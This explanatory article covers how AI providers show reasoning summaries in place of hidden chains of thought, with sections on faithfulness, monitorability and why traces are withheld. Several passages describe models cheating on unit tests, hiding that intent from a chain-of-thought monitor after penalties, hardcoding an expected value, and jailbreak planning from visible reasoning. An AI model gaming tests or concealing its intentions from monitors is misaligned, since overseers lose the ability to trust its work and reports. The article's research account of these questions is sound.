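# Reasoning summaries: what AI providers show of a model's hidden chain of thought

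## What is a reasoning summary, and what does it stand in for?

A reasoning summary is a short, readable account of the reasoning that an AI model writes out before it answers a question. The company that runs the model shows users this summary in place of the full reasoning, which stays hidden. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all do this. Google calls the result a thought summary, and Anthropic calls it summarized thinking.

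### What a reasoning model does

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on all the text before it, including the user's question and what the model has already written. An ordinary chatbot starts answering immediately, but a reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. Later steps can build on earlier ones because the earlier ones are now part of the text the model is working from.

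Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, has a sample question about the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In the working, dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves no remainder, so the answer is 21. Each division is easy, but each one after the first needs the remainder from the one before. A model that had to give the answer at once would have to reach it without writing down any of these steps.

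Models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. They attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever kind of working led to correct answers. Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, defines a reasoning model by this training and the intermediate text together, and counts GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, as one. The approach reached the public two years earlier with OpenAI's o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and change approach when the current one was failing. On a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, it solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. Its accuracy also rose as it used more computation on each problem, which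 is why long chains of thought are worth generating.

A chain of thought can be very long. OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models says the reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem, and recommends that newcomers set aside at least 25,000 for the reasoning and the answer together. Google's developer guide sets the maximum for one of its models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 32,768 tokens of thinking, or about 25,000 English words. Much of that length comes from failed approaches, which stay in the text along with their replacements and any checks. A model that uses tools may also reason again after every search or test run. Simple recall doesn't require this reasoning, and Google lists "Where was DeepMind founded?" among the questions for which a developer could switch thinking off.

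### Three texts behind one reply

A single reply from a reasoning model can therefore involve three texts.

- The **raw trace** is the full, unedited chain of thought. The tokens in it are reasoning tokens, and the provider counts and bills them even when the user cannot read them.
- The **reasoning summary** is a shorter text made from the raw trace. The model that makes it is the summarizer, which at Anthropic is a different model from the one doing the reasoning.
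- The **answer** is what the reasoning model writes for the user.

Readers can easily mistake the summary for the trace, partly because of how providers label it. Anthropic delivers the summary in a field named "thinking", although it tells developers in its guide that the text there is never the raw chain of thought. The reply also includes an encrypted copy of the raw trace so that the customer's software can send it back with the next request, but the customer cannot decrypt it.

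Even a complete raw trace does not record everything the model computes. The network does an enormous amount of arithmetic to produce each token, and the intermediate values, called activations, do not appear in the text. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), attributes a lot of the models' capability to reasoning in words, but adds that they are becoming much smarter even without it. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that the company did not intend the change.

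### The capital of France

An example in OpenAI's guide shows a model's answer alongside a summary of its reasoning. The code sends the model the question "What is the capital of France?" and requests a summary. The answer, "The capital of France is Paris," is six words long, while the summary runs to more than 70 under the heading "Answering a simple question". Written in the first person, the summary describes the question as straightforward and the fact as well known. It then raises the idea of adding "a hint of that charm", since Paris is famous for its history, art and culture, and ends with a decision to reply directly, without "any extra fluff".

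A reader can infer little more from this than that the model wrote some reasoning before it answered, and that the summarizer's account of that reasoning is mostly about tone. A separate field in the reply gives the number of reasoning tokens, so the reader can also find out how long the hidden text was.

The reader cannot tell whether the raw trace mentions the charm of Paris at all. The "I" in the summary doesn't help, because the summarizer writes as if it were the reasoning model. The answer is short and doesn't mention charm, as the summary would suggest, but a summarizer that invented plausible reasoning could have produced the same match. The summary also doesn't explain how the model came up with "Paris", apart from the remark that everybody knows it.

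For questions like this one, the reasoning may have had little to do with the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, two "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, and whose full traces can be read. They trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through the trace. They then gave another language model the same unfinished trace and had it judge whether the text already pointed to an answer. On multiple-choice questions that mainly test recall, the probes could often identify the final answer near the beginning, well before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions the gap was much smaller, and for DeepSeek-R1 the two methods improved at almost the same rate over the course of the trace. Naming the capital of France is almost pure recall,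 so the model very likely had "Paris" available before it wrote any reasoning. A summary of the reasoning would look the same whether or not it did.

### How much a provider shows

Providers can show all of a model's reasoning, hide all of it, or show part of it, to varying degrees. The Paris question can illustrate this range.

Some providers show none of the model's reasoning, so the user gets only the six-word answer and perhaps a token count. This is the default on many of Anthropic's recent models, which return an empty "thinking" field unless the developer asks for more. The next level up is a short label, such as the heading "Answering a simple question" on its own or a status line that changes as the model works. Anthropic has a setting for status lines like these, though they condense notes that the model writes for the person watching, which are separate from its reasoning. A detailed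 summary, like the paragraph about charm and fluff, shows more. The full trace includes every token of the reasoning, and anyone running an open-weight model can read it.

This range measures only how much is shown, so a page-long summary can still be less accurate than a three-word label. The provider also limits how much a customer can see. OpenAI includes no summary unless the developer requests one, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw trace.

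Part of the reason for that ceiling is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The small "distilled" versions of DeepSeek-R1 are an example. A raw trace gives a rival far more to train on than an answer alone, because it contains the steps as well as the result.

### From the summary back to the cause

Someone who reads a summary to find out why a model gave its answer relies on two things. **Summary fidelity** is how accurately the summary represents the raw trace, including what it drops, adds or reorders. **Trace faithfulness** is how accurately the raw trace represents what produced the answer.

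Anyone who has both the summary and the original chain of thought can check fidelity by comparing them, though with a closed model that usually means only the provider. Checking faithfulness takes an experiment, because there is no second text to compare. For instance, a researcher can change something in the question and see whether the answer changes while the stated reasons stay the same.

The term "faithfulness" is older than reasoning models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) used it to mean how accurately an explanation reflects a model's true reasoning process, and contrasted it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paper described a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. Such an explanation gives readers no reason to doubt it.

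*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents this idea as a diagram of the prompt $P$, the chain of thought $C$ and the answer $A$. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer through the trace, $P \rightarrow C \rightarrow A$. In unfaithful reasoning, there is also a shortcut, $P \rightarrow A$. One way to look for a shortcut is the conditional mutual information $I(P; A \mid C)$, which measures how much the prompt reveals about the answer once the trace is known. A value close to zero means that the trace contains nearly everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, but it doesn't show that the model used the trace to reach the answer. For example, if a trace contains the sentence "the capital is Paris", the prompt adds nothing more about the answer, even if the model would have answered "Paris" without a trace.

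Either link can fail while the other holds, as two invented cases show.

Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a function that fails a test. In the raw trace, the model tries two repairs, and neither works. It then writes that it will make the function return 4.72, the number the test expects, whatever the input, and does so. The trace is faithful because this decision produced the code. But from the summary, the programmer learns only that the model investigated a rounding error and updated the function so that the test passes. The summary lacks fidelity to the trace because it omits the decision to return a fixed number.

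Suppose a manager pastes in offers from two suppliers and mentions that the chief executive plays golf with the owner of one of them. In the trace, the model compares price, delivery and warranty, and recommends the golfing partner's firm. The summary reproduces this comparison without error. When someone deletes the remark about golf and runs the question twenty more times, the model recommends the other firm every time, with an equally tidy comparison. The summary has perfect fidelity to the trace, but the trace lacks faithfulness because it omits the remark that tipped the decision.

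The remedies also differ. Publishing the raw trace would have immediately exposed the trick with 4.72, but neither that nor a better summarizer would have helped the manager.

### Monitorability

How much it matters that a chain of thought is imperfectly faithful depends on what the reader uses it for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, says that chains of thought may not perfectly reflect a model's internal computation, but that in current leading models they often correlate with its high-level reasoning. That is enough for some purposes. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued for checking traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave, while accepting that this would miss some misbehaviour.

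**Monitorability** is how well a given reader or program can detect a property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating, from the text it receives. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes it from faithfulness and specifies that whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning must appear in the trace in a form the monitor can read. The rest of the trace does not have to be accurate.

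Monitorability therefore depends on the text, the reader and the question together. In the programmer's case, the raw trace is highly monitorable for cheating, but the summary is not monitorable for it at all. In the manager's case, neither text reveals the influence of the golf remark, though the trace might still show whether the model had misread a price. The reader matters because a person skimming 20,000 tokens can easily miss the one line about 4.72 that a program reading every token would flag.

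## How is a summary made and delivered?

If a customer's software requests a summary, it does so in the same message that carries the question. In Anthropic's example, a program sends a question about the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 to Claude Opus 5.5, one of the company's current models. The message allows 16,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together. One setting in the message lets the model decide how much to think, and another requests the thinking in summarized form.

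### From the question to the reply

Anthropic then handles the request in five steps.

1. Claude Opus 5.5 writes its raw trace on Anthropic's servers. On a simple question the model may skip this step, and the reply then contains no thinking at all.
2. A different model, the summarizer, condenses the trace. Anthropic says this adds very little delay, and the summary can go out in pieces as they become ready.
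3. The customer's software receives the pieces and joins them. The sample shows two, and the first ends after the first division.
4. An encrypted copy of the full trace follows the last piece of the summary.
5. The answer arrives. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote it with the raw trace in front of it.

Google's process looks much the same to the customer. According to *Gemini thinking*, a Google guide for developers, the customer's software receives parts of the summary while the model is still generating, then an encrypted item, then the answer. If the developer turns streaming off, Google sends a single summary with the finished reply.

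When a provider sends a summary in pieces, the summarizer must describe the early part of a trace before the model has written the rest, and it can't take back text that the customer has already read. If the model spends 5,000 tokens on one approach and then abandons it, the customer may read a confident account of that approach before learning that the model tried something else.

Anthropic also states that the thinking model never receives the summary. A mistake in the summary therefore cannot affect the answer, but the model cannot correct it either. This can cause confusion when the conversation continues. If a user writes back, "In your reasoning you called the second method unreliable," the user is quoting the summarizer. The model has at most its own trace to refer to, and the word "unreliable" may not be in it.

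### What the greatest-common-divisor block contains

Anthropic returns the thinking in a block with two fields, one for readable text and one for the encrypted copy. In the sample reply, the readable text names the Euclidean algorithm (the method of repeated division) and then gives three lines of arithmetic:

$$1071 = 2 \times 462 + 147$$
$$462 = 3 \times 147 + 21$$
$$147 = 7 \times 21 + 0$$

It ends with the greatest common divisor, 21. Anthropic's guide also has a streamed version of the same request. The arithmetic is identical, but the text opens with a first-person sentence about needing to find the divisor.

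Every line of this is correct, and a reader can check it. But the block looks like complete working, and a reader can't tell from it how much the summarizer left out. The trace may have been hardly longer than the summary. Or the model may have first split both numbers into prime factors, $1071 = 3^2 \times 7 \times 17$ and $462 = 2 \times 3 \times 7 \times 11$, multiplied the shared factors to get 21, and only then confirmed the result by division. A summarizer could reduce that longer trace to the same lines.

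If the developer changes "summarized" to "omitted", the block still arrives with the encrypted copy, followed by the answer, but the readable field that held the three equations is empty. The customer can still tell that the model reasoned, because Anthropic sends no block when the model skips reasoning. The answer starts to appear sooner, since the server doesn't have to send a summary first. Anthropic recommends this setting for products that don't show thinking to their users.

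The customer may still see the method when the summary is omitted. In the sample answer, the model begins by naming the Euclidean algorithm and describing it as repeated division. The model wrote this explanation for the user, so it doesn't necessarily follow the order or content of the trace.

### The encrypted copy

Providers send customers an unreadable copy of the model's reasoning because the model may need it again. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a model to inspect a repository (a project's collection of code) and identify the likely bug, then asks it in the next request to fix the bug. To answer the first request, the model may have examined several files and ruled most of them out. If the second request contained only the visible messages, the model would have its diagnosis but not the reasoning behind it.

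The simplest solution is for the provider to store the trace. The customer's software then refers to the previous response by its identification number, and the provider retrieves the reasoning. OpenAI offers Zero Data Retention to customers who don't want it to keep their data. Their software instead keeps an encrypted copy of the trace, called an **encrypted reasoning block**, and returns it with the next request. The provider decrypts the block and gives the original reasoning back to the model.

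OpenAI calls the field that holds this copy "encrypted_content", Anthropic calls it a "signature", and Google calls it a "thought signature". A Gemini reply always includes one, even after minimal reasoning. Google can manage these signatures on its own servers, but developers who manage the conversation themselves must send back every thought block unchanged.

The block matters most when a model uses tools. To get today's weather, for example, a model stops partway through its work, sends a request to the customer's software, and continues when the result comes back. Anthropic treats the whole sequence as one turn and requires the software to return the thinking blocks along with the weather. Google's *Thought signatures* describes checks that are stricter for Gemini 3 models than for earlier ones and apply even at the lowest thinking level.

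Providers restrict where a customer can reuse a block. According to Anthropic, its API (the interface a customer's software uses to reach the model) now checks that a block comes back with the same standing instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they differ, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to let Anthropic remove the block and have the model continue without it. Blocks from Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent models also work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. OpenAI discards earlier reasoning when a customer switches to a different family of models or to another organisation's account, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation.

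### What a developer can choose

The table shows the settings that the three companies documented for their APIs in late 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | "auto", "concise" or "detailed" | "summarized", "omitted" or "updates" (in beta) | "auto" or "none"; an on/off switch in the older version of the API |
| Default | No summary | "omitted" on recent models; "summarized" on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | No summary |
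| Who writes the summary | A "summarizer" that OpenAI doesn't name | A different model from the one doing the reasoning | The thinking model, by Google's wording; the guides mention no separate summarizer |
| Conditions | The customer may first have to verify its organisation to get summaries from the latest models | "updates" needs a special beta header in the request | Available on free and paid plans |
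| Does any setting return the raw trace? | No | No | No |

All three companies now leave the summary out by default on their current models, although Anthropic used to include it.

OpenAI's settings select among summarizers. The "auto" setting picks the most detailed summarizer available for the model, which for most models is currently the same as "detailed". Not every model has supported every setting. For example, OpenAI's guide says that its computer-use model supports "concise" and o4-mini supports "detailed".

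Anthropic's "updates" setting shows the model's status notes but not its reasoning. In Anthropic's example, a developer asks Claude to find out why a login test fails after an hour. Before editing a file, Claude reports that the program never renews an expired login token and says it is about to add the missing step. The customer receives a block containing a condensed version of this note, usually a sentence or two. When the customer's software returns that block, the model receives the full note.

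Under the "summarized" setting, these progress notes arrive in the same type of block as summaries of reasoning, and Anthropic says that a customer cannot tell them apart. A developer reading the thinking from a long coding job is therefore reading a mixture of condensed reasoning and condensed remarks that the model intended for an audience.

The level of detail can also vary within a single summary. Summaries from Anthropic's older models, up to and including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, are more detailed at the start. Anthropic says this helps developers refine their prompts. A reader who doesn't know about this pattern might conclude that the model thought hardest at the start.

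Google's documentation is less clear about what writes the summaries. *Gemini thinking* says the thinking models generate full thoughts "and then output summaries", which suggests that the same model does both but could equally be shorthand for a system with several parts. Google's guide for Firebase, a toolkit for building apps, calls the summaries "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts" without saying what synthesizes them. It also recommends testing prompts in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out models, where developers can "view the full thinking process", but it doesn't say whether that means the raw trace. Google does say explicitly that the API returns only the summary.

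Whichever setting they choose, customers pay for all the hidden reasoning tokens, not for the shorter summary they can read. In one of Google's examples, a logic puzzle, the model used 297 tokens for thinking and 171 for the answer. Google's guides are inconsistent on billing, since the Firebase guide also counts the summary as output tokens. OpenAI warns that customers can pay for an empty reply if the reasoning uses up the token limit before the answer begins.

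### Asking for the reasoning in the answer

Someone who receives no summary might ask the model to write its reasoning into the answer. Anthropic warns that several of its models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, may refuse such a request, and it tells developers to read the thinking blocks instead. Claude Fable 5 also has safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for particular kinds of content. Anthropic says these target extraction of the model's summarized thinking, as well as cyberattack techniques and biology.

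The refusal carries the label "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic delivers it as a successful response, so a developer whose software checks only for errors won't notice it. Users of a product built on Claude therefore cannot count on the chat window for an account of the reasoning. The company that makes the product has to turn summaries on in its own software and decide where to display them.

### Why a summary can come back empty

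Turning summaries on does not guarantee that one will arrive. Google gives three reasons why a thought block may contain a signature but no summary:

- the request was simple and the model didn't reason enough to produce one;
- the developer switched summaries off;
- the thought was of a type, such as an image, that may have no text summary.

Google tells developers to write software that can handle an empty summary. When Anthropic withholds part of the reasoning for safety reasons, the customer gets a separate type of block that contains encrypted data and no readable text. Anthropic's progress notes can also be blank under any display setting.

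OpenAI's customers have also reported missing or empty summaries that none of these reasons explains. In July 2025, a developer opened a thread on the company's forum titled *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. The developer had asked for detailed summaries from o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models at the time, and received none in more than 90% of cases. Another user reported a single o3 response with 12 empty summaries. A third found that o3's summaries broke when the model had access to a web search tool, and that GPT-5 returned at least half of its summaries, but only with the setting on "auto".

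An OpenAI representative replied that the omissions were "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the request included tools. The company had improved how it produced summaries for GPT-5 and planned to do the same for o3. The representative reminded developers that they would get no summaries until OpenAI verified their organisation. When someone later reported the same problem with GPT-5.2, the reply was that summaries would still occasionally be blank when requests included tools.

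The 90% figure comes from a developer who went to the forum because of the problem, so it isn't an estimate of how often o3's summaries failed for everyone. The link with tools is better supported, because several developers noticed it and OpenAI confirmed it. Some of the developers found that the missing summaries were the ones just before a tool call, which would have described why the model was about to search, edit a file or run a program. OpenAI suggested leaving the tools out of the request, but that doesn't help a developer whose product depends on them.

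A second fault, unrelated to tools, affected the "concise" setting. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, forum user JD42 reported in 2026 that the setting had worked on GPT-5.2 for several weeks and then started returning nothing. "Auto" and "detailed" still worked, but switching to them made streamed responses one to two seconds slower. Another forum member reproduced the fault on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini and reported it to OpenAI. OpenAI's reference page listed "concise" as available on all reasoning models after GPT-5, so JD42 could not have predicted the fault from the documentation.

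A blank summary is poor evidence that the model did no reasoning. The token count is a better guide. If the count is 6,000, the model reasoned at length even though the summary is blank.

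## Why show a summary instead of the full reasoning?

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it cited three considerations for hiding the raw reasoning trace: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the trace for signs of bad behaviour. It acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages. In the same announcement, it published traces it had selected from o1-preview's work on several difficult problems.

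OpenAI argued for only one of its reasons, monitoring. It didn't explain what it meant by user experience or how hiding the reasoning gives a company an advantage.

### The argument from monitoring

Spelled out, the argument has five steps.

1. A company can read a model's trace for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user.
2. This works only if the trace reflects what the model is going to do. If the company trains the model to write traces that follow its content rules or please users, the model may learn to write acceptable traces whatever it does next. The company must therefore leave the trace out of that training.
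3. Without that training, the trace will sometimes break the rules. A model working out how to refuse a question about poisons might first list a few poisons.
4. The company doesn't want to show such text to its users, so it hides the trace.
5. A second model can write a summary that does follow the rules, and the company can show that.

OpenAI made the first four points in 2024, assuming that the trace is "faithful and legible". It explained the fifth in March 2025, when it suggested that a company could use a separate "summarizer or sanitizer" to show users acceptable text without putting strong pressure on the trace itself.

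Researchers can test the second step by training a model to produce acceptable-looking traces and checking how this affects its behaviour. The fourth step is a decision about what to publish, and another company could choose differently.

### What happened when OpenAI penalized bad thoughts

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes such a test. The researchers were training a reasoning model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini on programming tasks. In each task, the model received a partly written code repository and had to make all the unit tests pass. A unit test is a short program that checks whether one piece of code works. The model alternated between writing reasoning and taking actions such as viewing or editing a file.

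A model can pass unit tests by cheating, for example by switching them off. To catch this, researchers prompted an older model, GPT-4o, to monitor either the model's actions alone or its actions and chain of thought together. The monitor that also read the chain of thought caught many cheats that the other missed, and rarely missed one that the other caught. Often the plan was explicit in the trace, in phrases like "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also says that reading traces can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

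The researchers then gave the model a lower reward whenever the monitor flagged its trace, and compared this model with one trained the same way without the penalty. The penalized model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often, but it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. OpenAI plotted these rates over the course of training and gave no single percentage for them.

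Two of the published traces show the difference. In the first, the unpenalized model writes that it can define a function that skips every test, then adds that function. In the second, the penalized model goes through possible causes of the bug and mentions a "test adapted to behavior" only in the last line, as an alternative. It then replaces the test's check with a line that does nothing. For the earlier function that always returns 4.72, the equivalent would be a long trace about rounding errors with no mention of the fixed number.

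This is good evidence that strong, direct pressure on a trace can make it useless for detecting what the pressure targets. Its support for OpenAI's 2024 argument is limited, though, because the monitor in the penalty experiment read only the trace. The researchers chose this restriction to study pressure on the trace in isolation. A monitor that also saw the edits would have had a much better chance of noticing a deleted check.

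The experiment penalized thoughts about cheating, whereas in 2024 OpenAI had ruled out training the trace to follow its content policies and suit users' preferences. Training a model not to swear in its trace, for example, might not change what it writes there about cheating, and the experiment doesn't settle whether it would. OpenAI reports that light training pressure on the trace can produce more capable and better-behaved models, but it advises extreme caution even then, because a developer would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intentions.

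### Showing a trace without training on it

A company could show users the full trace without using their reactions in training. The damage in the experiment came from the penalty, since nobody was shown the traces. On this view, the second step of the argument is a good reason for not training on the trace, but it doesn't justify hiding it.

In February 2025, Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw thinking visible to users. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains that the company had not applied its usual character training to the thinking, because it wanted to give the model as much leeway as possible in reaching an answer. Users might therefore find the thinking colder than Claude's normal replies, and sometimes wrong or half-baked.

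In rare cases, when the model's thinking touched on subjects such as dangerous weapons, Anthropic encrypted the relevant part and told the user that the rest was unavailable. The model could still use the hidden part to work out a harmless answer. So a company that won't publish rule-breaking text can withhold just that text and show the remainder, instead of summarizing everything.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* says that visible traces would let users notice and report problems, but could also put significant legal and reputational pressure on the company to train the trace to "look safe". A screenshot of one offensive line can spread widely, and retraining the model is an obvious way to prevent another. The paper doesn't recommend for or against showing traces.

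Companies could even apply this pressure unintentionally. They pay people to rate a model's answers, then use the ratings to train a reward model, a program that scores answers during later training. If the raters can see the trace, an ugly one may lead them to give a good answer a lower score. The reward model then learns their preference and passes it on to the model being trained, even though the reward model is never given the traces. A summary could presumably create the same pressure if raters saw it, although the summarizer would already have removed much of what might put them off.

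Anthropic raised another possibility, which it called much more speculative: a model that learns during training that its thoughts will be shown might start to hide some of them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, reports an experiment relevant to part of this. Researchers asked 13 reasoning models to change how they wrote their traces, for instance by using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The frontier models among them complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Telling the models they were being monitored raised compliance only slightly.

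Avoiding a word on request is only a rough stand-in for concealing a plan, so the result can't rule out deliberate hiding, especially in later models. But it suggests that knowing about a reader made little difference to what the tested models wrote in their traces. The researchers said direct training pressure was still a danger.

### Does publication lead to training?

The reply is about how companies behave, so the best evidence would be a company that published its traces, received complaints and then started training the traces. The known cases fit this pattern less clearly.

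DeepSeek is the closest. It published R1's traces and it also trained them. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an earlier version, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek rewarded only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of the trace's words that were in the intended language:

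$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The reward is the share of words in the trace that are in the target language, so a 1,000-word trace with 900 words in English earns 0.9 if English is the target. When DeepSeek tried this reward on a smaller model, the traces stayed in one language, maths performance held up, and coding performance fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find single-language traces easier to read.

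DeepSeek also trained R1 for harmlessness, using a reward model built from 106,000 prompts and responses labelled safe or unsafe. This reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning trace. For helpfulness, DeepSeek scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, so it evidently knew that scoring a trace might distort it.

This fits the prediction that a company with visible traces will clean them up, but doesn't prove it. *DeepSeek-R1* gives risk, bias and harmful content as the reasons for the harmlessness score and doesn't mention publication. A company could want to remove those things even from traces it kept private.

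Claude 3.7 Sonnet is evidence against this, since Anthropic showed the model's thinking without applying character training to that thinking. But Anthropic called the display a research preview and said it would reconsider whether to show thinking in future models. A short trial doesn't show whether a company would still leave the reasoning untrained after years of complaints.

Hiding a trace doesn't guarantee that it stays out of training, either. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward signal. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not show customers the full raw traces of any of these models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the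 AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that a few hours of work would have been enough to notice the larger error in the 4.6 models. Redwood argues that the exposure significantly reduces confidence that the trace would reveal an intention to misbehave.

Redwood Research also credits OpenAI with apparently keeping its traces out of training, and has heard that people there put a lot of effort into it. OpenAI hides its traces too, so the difference between the two companies seems to come from how careful they were in training. Hiding traces may remove one source of pressure, but it is a weak safeguard compared with checking what the reward model receives, which a company can do whether or not it shows the traces to anyone.

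### Competitors and misuse

OpenAI's commercial reason for hiding the reasoning was "competitive advantage." In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published the day o1 came out, software developer Simon Willison (2024) gave the usual interpretation, that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from distilling reasoning it had paid to develop.

The distilled versions of R1 suggest what a rival could gain from seeing a model's full reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples prepared while training R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they outperformed the ordinary instruction-following versions of the same models. DeepSeek was training on its own material and gave the smaller models away, but a rival with access to another company's traces could use the same method.

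OpenAI still gives this reason openly. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, says OpenAI shows at most a summary both because the trace may include "unaligned content", such as reasoning about answers that would break its policies, and for "competitive reasons". That passage doesn't mention monitoring. OpenAI hasn't dropped the idea of monitoring, since it reaffirmed in March 2026 that it would not apply direct training pressure to its traces, but that commitment doesn't cover who may read them.

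Anthropic says in its developer guide that summaries keep the full benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse", but doesn't specify the misuse. It could mean copying by rivals. It could also mean jailbreaking, or writing prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. In its 2025 post on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company warned that attackers might use visible thinking to plan better jailbreaks. For example, if a trace shows that the model considers a question about drug doses acceptable because the user claims to be a nurse, an attacker who reads it knows to make the same claim next time.

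A summary prevents this only if it omits the remark about the nurse. Similarly, a summary protects the provider from copying to the extent that it omits what a rival could learn from, and how much it omits is a separate question. Showing nothing would be safer if preventing misuse were the only aim.

The commercial reason also makes the monitoring argument harder to judge. A company worried about rivals would hide its traces even if publishing them posed no danger to monitoring, so hiding them is no evidence that OpenAI found the monitoring argument persuasive.

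### The cost to developers

Willison objected to the decision as a developer who builds software on these models. He wrote that "interpretability and transparency are everything to me", and that running a complex prompt without seeing key details of how the model handled it was a big step backwards. At that point the summaries appeared only in ChatGPT, so developers using the API paid for reasoning tokens but got neither the trace nor a summary.

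Developers have a harder time finding the cause of an error when they can't see the full reasoning. For example, a developer might ask a model to add up a company's invoices for March and get the wrong total. The full reasoning might show that the model read 03/04 as 4 March when the company meant 3 April. Adding a line about date formats to the prompt would fix the error. With only the wrong total, the developer has to guess whether the fault lies in the dates, the currency, a duplicate invoice or the arithmetic.

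OpenAI said it tried to partly make up for hiding the trace by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from it in the answer. That could help a user who wants the method behind a correct solution, but it does little for the developer with the invoices. The training wouldn't lead the model to report that it misread a date, because nothing in the trace identifies the misreading as a mistake.

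A summary would help somewhat if it happened to mention how the model read the dates. But a summarizer condensing 10,000 tokens has to drop most of them, without information about which detail the developer is looking for. Willison's complaint therefore applies to summaries too, though less strongly.

### Length, language and speed

The best case for summaries is that they make the product easier to use. The longest trace Gemini 2.5 Pro can write is about 25,000 words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take 100 minutes, which few people who ask a chatbot a question want to do.

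A summary can make a step in the model's reasoning easy to follow. Willison quotes a line from a summary that ChatGPT displayed while o1-preview was solving a crossword, in which the model was considering "CONS" in place of "LIES" for 1 Across. Anybody who has done a crossword will understand that immediately, but in the full trace the model may have gone through many other words first.

A summarizer can write in the user's language, whatever language or mixture of languages the trace is in. It leaves the trace unchanged, so the provider gets readable text without putting training pressure on the reasoning. DeepSeek instead made R1's reasoning itself readable by changing how the model reasons, which slightly reduced its coding performance.

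Speed is a weaker reason to show a summary. The summarizer works from reasoning the model has already written, so it can't speed up that reasoning, and summarizing it delays the answer. A summary gives people something to read during a wait that could last several minutes with o1, but showing the raw reasoning would do the same.

### Which reasons call for a summary?

Length, readability and language are good reasons to write a summary, but they don't justify withholding the full trace. A product could show the summary with a button beneath it that opens the trace. Nobody would have to press the button, and developers like Willison would have what they asked for.

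If users could choose to see the full reasoning, competitors and people looking for jailbreaks would do so every time. That risk justifies withholding the reasoning, at least from the provider's point of view. But it doesn't explain why providers show a summary, since showing only the answer would reveal less.

Monitoring falls between the two. It requires a company to keep the trace out of training, so it justifies removing the button only if publishing the trace would make the company break that rule. DeepSeek's case makes this plausible, and Anthropic's trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests it isn't inevitable. If the risk is real, a summary is more useful than showing nothing because it gives users some view of the reasoning, which may reduce demand for the trace. Any pressure to make the text presentable also falls first on the summarizer.

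## What did DeepSeek-R1 lead OpenAI to change?

For nearly five months after o1-preview came out in September 2024, ChatGPT showed users only an outline of the model's reasoning. A collapsible panel listed the stages under what TechTalks' *What to know about OpenAI o3-mini* (2025) called "very vague titles". OpenAI kept the same summarizer when the full o1 replaced the preview in December. It also threatened to ban users who tried to trick o1 into revealing its full reasoning, according to Jackson (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*.

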